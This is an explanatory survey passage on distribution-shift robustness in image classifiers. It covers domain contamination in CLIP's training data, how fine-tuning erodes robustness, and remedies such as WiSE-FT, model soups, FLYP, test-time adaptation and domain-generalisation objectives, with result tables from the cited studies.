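The main experiment compares CLIP models, each trained from scratch on 57 million images. One was trained only on LAION-Natural. Two others were trained on the same images with 13 or 16 million of them replaced by renditions, and a fourth was trained on a random sample of LAION-200M. The natural columns give averages over five test sets (ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs). The rendition columns give averages over seven (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's other five styles).

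| Training data | Natural, standard | Rendition, standard | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |

On the standard test sets, including 16 million renditions in the training data nearly doubles accuracy on renditions, while accuracy on natural images stays at about 37%. Better general object recognition therefore can't explain the 19.5-point gain on renditions. The gain grows to 24.3 points on the cleaned sets, which makes sense because the standard rendition sets contained some photographs that were easy for the photograph-only model.

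A model doesn't seem to need many renditions. The random sample contains an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million renditions, yet the model trained on it did about as well as the one trained with 13 million. The sample's ambiguous images may also have helped, but the team did not study their effect separately.

The team also compared training on natural images alone with training on random LAION samples, using 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the natural-only model had about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample on most cleaned rendition sets. The 2025 conference version of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* extends the comparison down to 4 million images and reports the same gap. If more photographs were enough to teach CLIP to recognise drawings, the gap should have narrowed as the datasets grew.

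### What renditions don't explain

The effect of leaving renditions out of the training data depends on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained only on natural images had the lowest effective robustness of all the LAION-trained models, much closer to that of ResNets trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A taken together, leaving out renditions made almost no difference to effective robustness.

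The paper's wording is stronger than this in places. Its abstract describes an "illusion of OOD generalization", and its discussion calls domain contamination "what drives CLIP's robustness". That fairly describes most of the effect for renditions. But a CLIP model trained almost only on photographs keeps whatever advantage LAION training gives on shifts between photographs, so that advantage must come from something other than domain contamination.

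CLIP's performance on ObjectNet might come from another form of domain contamination. People upload pictures of cluttered rooms and objects at odd angles, the conditions ObjectNet was meant to introduce. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found no sign of this at the level of single images. LAION was not noticeably closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet was, and deleting the 266,000 closest LAION images changed ObjectNet accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%. However, the same method had missed most of the contamination with renditions, and a classifier for unusual viewpoints would be harder to build than one for drawings. It is therefore still unclear whether CLIP generalises to ObjectNet or was trained on similar images.

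### Mixing photographs and renditions

With the two datasets separated, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues could vary the share of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The same range of mixtures gave the best combined accuracy on both domains at every size they tried.

The best ratio of renditions to natural images was between 1:3 and 1:1. The text of the conference version gives the same range, but its figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, which looks like an accidental reversal. The table above offers some support for the range in the text, since replacing about a quarter of the natural images with renditions brought a large gain with no visible downside. However, the table includes no mixture with more renditions than natural images.

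The range comes from fairly small training sets, because only 16 million renditions are available. An equal mixture of photographs and renditions therefore can't exceed 32 million images, and a mixture with three photographs per rendition can't exceed about 64 million. "Best" here also assumes that photographs and renditions matter equally, which is true of few applications.

In a second experiment, the team added renditions to a fixed set of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP evidently learns something from photographs that helps it classify renditions, although adding a few renditions helps more than adding a much larger number of photographs. The added renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns.

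### How far the result extends

All the CLIP models in the experiment use ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer, and were trained on at most 57 million images, about a seventh of the 400 million used for OpenAI's CLIP. The gap is stable from 4 to 57 million images, so a sudden change at 400 million is unlikely. But the experiment didn't test larger models, which might learn more from the same images.

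The experiment also covers only one pair of domains, which the team separated by texture. If CLIP shares the texture bias of convolutional networks, moving from photographs to drawings may be unusually hard. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect other domains to behave the same way, but a milder shift, such as from daytime to night-time photographs, could well show a smaller effect.

The study also did not control which objects appear in each dataset. If people draw some objects more often than they photograph them, LAION-Natural has too few examples of those objects, and part of the gap on renditions comes from this shortage rather than from missing styles. Accuracy on natural images is nearly constant, which suggests that this part is small.

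Classifier errors, by contrast, could make the measured effect of removing the domain somewhat smaller than the true effect. If 2% of LAION-Natural is not natural, it contains about a million stray images, and any renditions among them would raise the natural-only model's score.

### Unseen sketches of familiar objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied a case that neither experiment covers, in which a model has seen some drawings but none of the object in question. They built training sets by starting with photographs, mainly the half-million captioned images of ImageNet-Captions, and adding DomainNet images in chosen styles. They then tested each model on sketches of one fixed group of classes. Every model had seen photographs of those classes, but only the last one in the table had seen sketches of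 them.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles) | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All five styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

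Training on other styles improved accuracy considerably, even without any sketches from DomainNet's sketch collection. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. The model chooses among all DomainNet classes, so if it has seen sketches of only some of them, it may learn that any sketch must belong to one of those. To test this, they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closes about 70% of the gap between the first row and the last.

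Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar objects in a familiar style when the combination is new. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it could explain the 2023 pruning result, since the pruned LAION data still contained millions of renditions, but they note that other explanations remain possible. Their explanation is most plausible if pruning removed nearly all drawings of the tested classes. The procedure doesn't guarantee that, because it deleted images that resembled a test image, whether or not they showed the same class.

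Quick doodles were the exception. In one experiment, a model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had seen only in photographs and other styles. Removing style names from the captions didn't help. Kempf and colleagues found that the neurons contributing most to the model's answers overlapped less between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. They conclude that knowledge of an object carries over between styles only if the network processes both with enough of the same internal features.

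Like CLIP, ordinary classifiers trained on the same kinds of mixture improved with more styles, but they consistently scored lower. Kempf and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead to richer captions, whereas Fang and colleagues had earlier found that text adds little to robustness.

Whether the 30.1% in the second row counts as generalisation to an unseen domain depends on how broadly one defines a domain. Sketches were new to that model under DomainNet's categories, but Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues place clip art, paintings and sketches in a single rendition domain, and the model's training data already included many examples from it. In both papers' measurements, CLIP does poorly on drawings when trained only on photographs, adding other kinds of drawing helps, and adding the tested kind helps most.

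### Is covering a domain a way to be robust to it?

In practice, collecting images of a domain is a legitimate way to make a model robust to it. Few interventions have such a good record, since adding renditions did not reduce accuracy on photographs.

The reply is right about sketches, but CLIP's results seemed so important because they suggested that it would also work on kinds of images it had not seen. If CLIP recognises sketches because it has seen millions of drawings, its accuracy on them is no reason to expect good results on a new hospital's microscope slides or images from a new type of satellite sensor, which the web may hardly cover. The doodle results suggest that accuracy can be poor even in domains that the training data partly cover.

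Coverage also requires developers to know in advance which domains will matter, or to collect so much data that the right ones are probably included. Web collections cover styles that people like to post online quite well. A developer with a specialised task would do better to look for images like their own in the training data than to rely on an average over ImageNet's shifted test sets.

Outsiders can't check whether the training data for OpenAI's original CLIP included the test domain, because the company has not released that data. They can still test the model on images that are unlikely to resemble any on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces an out-of-distribution benchmark intended for web-scale models. The older test sets of sketches and renditions still measure how well such models handle drawings, but they no longer test performance on an unseen domain.

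## Keeping robustness when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned

A developer who has collected labelled images for a task will usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on them. This raises ID accuracy, but the model may lose the robustness it had. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compared a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with the same model used zero-shot.

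| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model less accurate on four of the five shifts. On the fifth, ImageNetV2, its accuracy rose by 6.3 points, but an ordinary model with the same rise in in-distribution accuracy would have gained about 12. Measured against a published baseline (a line with slope 0.92 and intercept −0.49 on the logit scale), the model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell from 5.8 points to roughly zero.

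CLIP's robustness comes mostly from its training data, so fine-tuning needs to teach the model a new task without losing what it learned from the web.

### When the robustness disappears

The baseline comes from *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues took networks pre-trained on a different dataset, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then faded, even though in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift were both still rising. Networks that started from random weights never rose significantly above the baseline.

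Effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 (a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set) and ImageNetV2 disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. However, a large ResNet pre-trained on JFT-300M kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

The height of the peak depended on the data:

- **Amount of pre-training data.** Networks pre-trained on larger random samples of JFT had higher peaks on CIFAR-10.1, up to about 32 million images. The team suspects that the effect levelled off because every network had the same number of training steps.
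- **Diversity.** Peaks were generally higher after pre-training on JFT than on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. JFT is both larger and more varied, so this comparison doesn't separate the two properties.
- **Difficulty of the fine-tuning examples.** Training on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than training on 5,000 random ones, but lower ID accuracy.

Networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection also reached a peak about one point lower if they were trained on the narrower 1,000-class version before being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

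At its peak, the JFT model correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every model in the standard testbed got wrong, or about 10% of them. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images and found no common pattern.

They then tried to prevent the loss. In case it came from the network forgetting its original task, they mixed ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 training of a ResNet-18. Its ImageNet accuracy then fell only from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without those images, but the network kept no more effective robustness. Preserving accuracy on the old task is evidently not enough to preserve robustness on the new one. Reusing the original output classes didn't help either, nor did gradually removing the easy examples.

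### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, propose an explanation for why fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Fine-tuning usually starts with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so the first predictions are poor, and training reduces the errors partly by changing the pre-trained features. These features change mainly for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. The output layer is then fitted to the changed features and works less well on other inputs, whose features have changed less.

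For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pre-training has produced one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight $v$, whose correct value is 2. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero.

1. If we train only the output layer, the feature stays as it is and training finds $v = 2$. The model is correct for every input.
2. If we train everything from $v = 0$, both $v$ and $b_1$ change. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1.
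3. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$.
4. The model now computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. It is perfect on the fine-tuning data, but for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

If full fine-tuning starts from $v = 2$, there is no error to correct and the feature doesn't change. This suggests training the output layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network.

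Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks with $k$ features. If $L$ is the expected squared error under shift, then at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $w_\star$ is the correct linear predictor, and $\varphi$ measures how far the initial output layer is from the right one. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the pre-trained features use and those missing from the fine-tuning data. The error in the pre-trained features is at most $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least variable direction. The bound is highest when the features are good and the output layer starts far from the right one. The comparison with output-layer training assumes that the same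 features determine the answer before and after the shift, so it doesn't cover a misleading bias in the fine-tuning data.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten shifts. Entity-30 and Living-17 change the subtypes within each class, for example from black bears to brown bears. In this version of FMoW, the training set has satellite images of North America, and the test set has images of Africa and Europe.

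| Test data | Whole network | Output layer only | Output layer, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL (new image source) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
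| Four ImageNet shifts, average | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| All ten shifts, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The last entry for the four ImageNet shifts follows from the ten-shift average. These shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

The two-stage method beats ordinary fine-tuning on all six individually listed shifts. Its gain over training only the output layer is less consistent. The gain is tiny on FMoW, and on Entity-30 the method is 0.9 points behind, though this is within the margin of error. On FMoW, its ID accuracy is also 4.7 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

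Other checks support the mechanism to varying degrees. Stopping fine-tuning when accuracy on the shifted data was highest, a point developers normally couldn't identify, raised its average accuracy under shift only to 61.3%. With a weaker pre-trained network, full fine-tuning did better than output-layer training on Living-17 under shift (71% against 66%), as expected if there is less to preserve. The two-stage method also changed the features on Living-17 about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning changed them only slightly more for ID images than for shifted ones (0.0188 against 0.0167), which is weak evidence for the uneven change that the theory depends on.

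Distortion can't be the whole explanation, because Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness rise and fall in much the same way when they trained only the output layer, which leaves the features unchanged. The large CLIP model behaves similarly. With only a new output layer, it reaches 85.2% on ImageNet and 75.8% on ImageNetV2, about 0.3 points above the baseline. An output layer fitted to ImageNet can rely on whichever features work best there, even if they are less reliable elsewhere.

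### Mixing the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, works after fine-tuning has finished. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute, and trying another $\alpha$ needs no new training. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, which is smaller than the model in the first table. The last row is calculated from the same baseline line as before.

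| Test set | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3% | 77.8% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 69.9% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 53.1% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 54.3% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 54.6% | 52.2% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
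| Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture is more accurate than both original models on every test set. Choosing at random between the two models for each image would give only the average of their accuracies, which is 74.8% on ImageNet.

Even so, the mixture keeps less than a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It is the better model to use because its in-distribution accuracy is 13 points higher, but WiSE-FT only slows the loss of effective robustness there.

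The best $\alpha$ depends on the shift. It is about 0.7 for ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and 0.3 or less for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. A developer who tunes $\alpha$ on ordinary validation images will therefore tend to choose a value that is too high for the larger shifts. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

They also tested six shifts outside this group, mostly with the larger CLIP model. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the FMoW scores are accuracy in the worst region.

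| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

WiSE-FT beats ordinary fine-tuning on all eleven shifts, but on the two video datasets it is less accurate than the original zero-shot model. Higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can account for the gain over fine-tuning on some datasets but not others. On FMoW, accuracy under shift rose by 3.5 points even though ID accuracy fell by 0.3. On CIFAR-10.1, ID accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%. Given that rise, the baseline trend between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift predicts a gain of about 1.9 points, slightly more than the actual 1.7.

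### Why mixing works

The explanation is simplest when fine-tuning changes only the output layer. The class scores are then a linear function of the changed weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a teapot, the zero-shot model scores "teapot" 5 points above "vase", and the fine-tuned model scores "vase" 2 points above "teapot". An equal average of the two models scores "teapot" 1.5 points higher. The average follows the more confident model, which helps if each model is more confident on the images it handles better.

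Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had the larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model generally had the larger gap under distribution shift. When the two models disagreed, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often on every ImageNet shift except ImageNetV2.

In a full network, the scores aren't linear in the weights, and averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and apparently stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high all along the straight line between the two models. Why accuracy stays high along this line is still an open problem.

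The starting weights of the output layer also matter. Kumar and colleagues began ordinary fine-tuning with a random output layer, while Wortsman and colleagues began with the one that CLIP builds from the class names. Both groups fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random output layer, whole network trained | 81.7% | 48.1% |
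| Zero-shot output layer, whole network trained | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| Output layer trained first, then whole network | 81.7% | 60.6% |
| Zero-shot output layer, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 64.4% |

ID accuracy is almost the same in every row, so most of the differences in accuracy under shift reflect effective robustness. A better starting point for the output layer helps, as the distortion theory predicts, and mixing the weights seems to help more. However, the two groups used different training settings, which matter a lot. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, changing the learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by up to 8 points.

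WiSE-FT also works for models other than CLIP. With BASIC, another image-text model, it raised average accuracy under ImageNet's shifts by over 7 points compared with fine-tuning alone. If a pre-trained model has no zero-shot classifier, researchers can first train an output layer on the frozen features and use the resulting model in place of the zero-shot one, as in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023).

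*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models that solve mathematics problems, combining the weights of early and late versions from the same fine-tuning run. The aim is to keep the early version's variety of answers and the later version's accuracy, so the result is not evidence about distribution shift.

### Averaging many fine-tuned models

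Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the version that does best on validation data. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead average the weights of several of these versions.

A uniform soup averages the weights of all the fine-tuned models. A greedy soup starts with the model that has the highest validation accuracy, then tries adding the others in order and keeps each one only if validation accuracy doesn't fall. This leaves out models whose weights don't combine well with the rest, for example because their learning rate was too high. Selection uses held-out ImageNet training images and no shifted data.

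The table gives results for 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32. The last column is the average over the same five ImageNet shifts as before.

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Averaged outputs of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |

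The uniform soup is less accurate on ImageNet than the best single model but 3.6 points more accurate under shift, so higher in-distribution accuracy can't explain its gain. The greedy soup does almost as well as averaging the outputs of all the models, but takes only as much compute to run as one model.

These are averages, so accuracy may not have improved on each of the five shifts. The benefit was much smaller for a stronger model, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on three billion JFT images. The greedy soup raised its ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94% and its average accuracy under shift from 84.68% to 85.02%.

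### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive objective with a classifier's loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keep the original objective. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then continues training both the image encoder and the text encoder. For image $i$ in a batch, the loss is

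$$-\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_i\cdot g_j)} - \log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j\cdot g_i)}$$

where $f_i$ is the representation of the image and $g_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The first term picks out the right caption for the image, and the second picks out the right image for the caption. After training, the model classifies images in the same way as zero-shot CLIP.

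FLYP's contrastive loss treats some correct captions as wrong, because a batch of 256 iWildCam photographs covers at most 182 classes and some images must share a class. But when Goyal and colleagues corrected for this, accuracy fell. Training both encoders on the same captions with an ordinary classification loss also did worse than FLYP. The contrastive loss itself seems to matter, although the team can't fully explain why.

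With CLIP ViT-B/16, FLYP was on average 4.2 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning across seven shifts (five from ImageNet, plus iWildCam and FMoW). Part of this gain is expected, since in-distribution (ID) accuracy also rose by 1.8 points. When each method's weights were mixed with the zero-shot weights, which for ordinary fine-tuning gives WiSE-FT, FLYP still led by about 2 points under shift and 1.6 points ID.

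That comparison uses the $\alpha$ with the best ID validation accuracy, which is not the best choice for WiSE-FT under large shifts. But on ImageNet, FLYP also had higher average accuracy under shift at any given ID accuracy, so the choice of $\alpha$ doesn't explain its lead there.

FLYP improved results on both WILDS tasks. On iWildCam, a larger CLIP model fine-tuned with FLYP beat the previous leader, a soup of more than 70 models, by 2.3 points on familiar cameras and 2.7 on new ones. These gains are nearly equal, so they are better evidence of a more accurate model than of a more robust one. For ImageNet, the reported advantage is an average over five shifts, which could hide a loss on one of them.

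### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's predictions during use, based on the unlabelled images the model has to classify. Its advantage over the fine-tuning methods above is that it uses the shifted inputs themselves. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 such methods in one codebase, starting from zero-shot CLIP.

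A typical method, TPT, makes many altered views of a test image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction over these views more confident. TPS uses the same principle but adjusts each class's representation directly. Other methods leave CLIP's weights unchanged and store information about earlier test images. OnZeta, for example, estimates how common each class is in the test data.

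| Method | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPT | 68.9% | 63.1% | 52.1% | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| OnZeta | 71.1% | 63.3% | 48.6% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| BCA | 68.1% | 63.1% | 56.1% | 75.3% | 35.8% |

TPS has the best average over the four shifts, but it also improves ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points. On the baseline line, an ImageNet gain of that size corresponds to a gain of about 3.8 points on ImageNetV2, more than the 3.1 points TPS achieved. As with other methods, its large gain on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret. Not all the methods help on every shift. BCA, which updates its estimates of each class from earlier test images, loses 10 points on sketches.

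With the same CLIP architecture, WiSE-FT does better than TPS on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT's ImageNet accuracy is 11 points higher, but unlike TPS, it needs labelled ImageNet images for training.

The altered views matter more than the number of update steps. Using more views improved TPS by up to 7.5 points, while taking more steps improved it by less than 0.8. Filtering out the uncertain views added another 7.8 points.

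Which method works better also depends on the kind of shift. DeYO, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers, raised accuracy on synthetic corruptions from 25.5% to 35.0%, but raised average accuracy on natural shifts by only 0.7 points. TPS raised accuracy by 5.8 points on natural shifts and 1.9 points on corruptions.

Adaptation can also fail badly if errors accumulate. TPT normally restores its original prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues let changes to the prompt build up instead, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images.

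## Training objectives that use domain or group labels, and what pre-training cannot repair

Test-time adaptation needs images from the shifted distribution. A developer who has none may still know which camera, hospital or group of people each training example came from. Several training objectives use these labels to favour patterns that hold in every training domain, since those patterns may also hold in a new one. Research on this problem is called domain generalisation.

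### The objectives

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the domain labels and minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

If 95% of the examples come from one hospital, a model can have a low average loss and still do badly on the rest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, the objective is

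$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to minimise the worst group's loss fails if applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group, but they may still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stopping training early, or penalising large weights more than usual, raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

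Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), looks for features $\Phi$ for which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every training domain $d$:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } d$$

If snow is a strong sign of a fox at one camera and a weak sign at another, the best weight for snow differs between the cameras, so the constraint excludes features that include snow. The exact problem is generally infeasible to solve, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out. The main theoretical guarantee covers only linear models with sufficiently diverse training domains. In practice, researchers add a penalty to the ordinary loss if the best classifiers differ between domains.

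Feature alignment trains the network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the first network to produce features that make this prediction fail. Alignment can remove useful information. If one camera photographs mostly deer and another mostly birds, for example, their features should differ. C-DANN reduces this problem by matching features within each class.

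### Ordinary training against eight alternatives

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped develop IRM, argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that published comparisons of these methods were unreliable because they used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. They built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight alternatives on seven datasets. In each experiment they hid one domain, trained on the others with 20 random combinations of settings, and picked the model that did best on held-out images from the training domains. They also tested two other ways of picking the model and repeated the whole study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

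The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for ERM and four of the alternatives. The average also includes VLCS and two artificial datasets of handwritten digits.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| DANN | 84.6% | 65.4% | 48.4% | 38.4% | 66.4% |
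| IRM | 84.4% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.1% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the model was selected. IRM and group DRO have lower averages mostly because of DomainNet. The published 2021 version has slightly different figures. Its PACS figures, as reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), are 86.2% for CORAL, 85.5% for ERM, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM.

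ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, for example by 2 points on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the gains came from a larger network (a ResNet-50), stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They don't claim that alternatives to ERM can never help.

Colored MNIST, one of the digit datasets, shows how an alternative to ERM could help. In this dataset, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. When the researchers chose settings using images from the training domains, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they used images from the hidden domain, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM can evidently reduce reliance on colour, but validation on the training domains didn't identify the settings that do so, probably because colour is still useful in those domains. A developer with no data from the new domain would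 have the same difficulty.

### Results on WILDS

DomainBed's datasets have only a few domains, and some differ as much as photographs and cartoons. WILDS has more realistic shifts and usually many more domains, such as the 323 cameras in iWildCam. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested three of the alternatives on WILDS, using validation data from outside the training distribution to choose settings. The table gives scores under shift. The measure differs between datasets, but higher is always better.

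| Dataset and shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, new batches of cell images | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, new molecular structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat fields in new places | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |
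| FMoW, later years (worst region) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150, new code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

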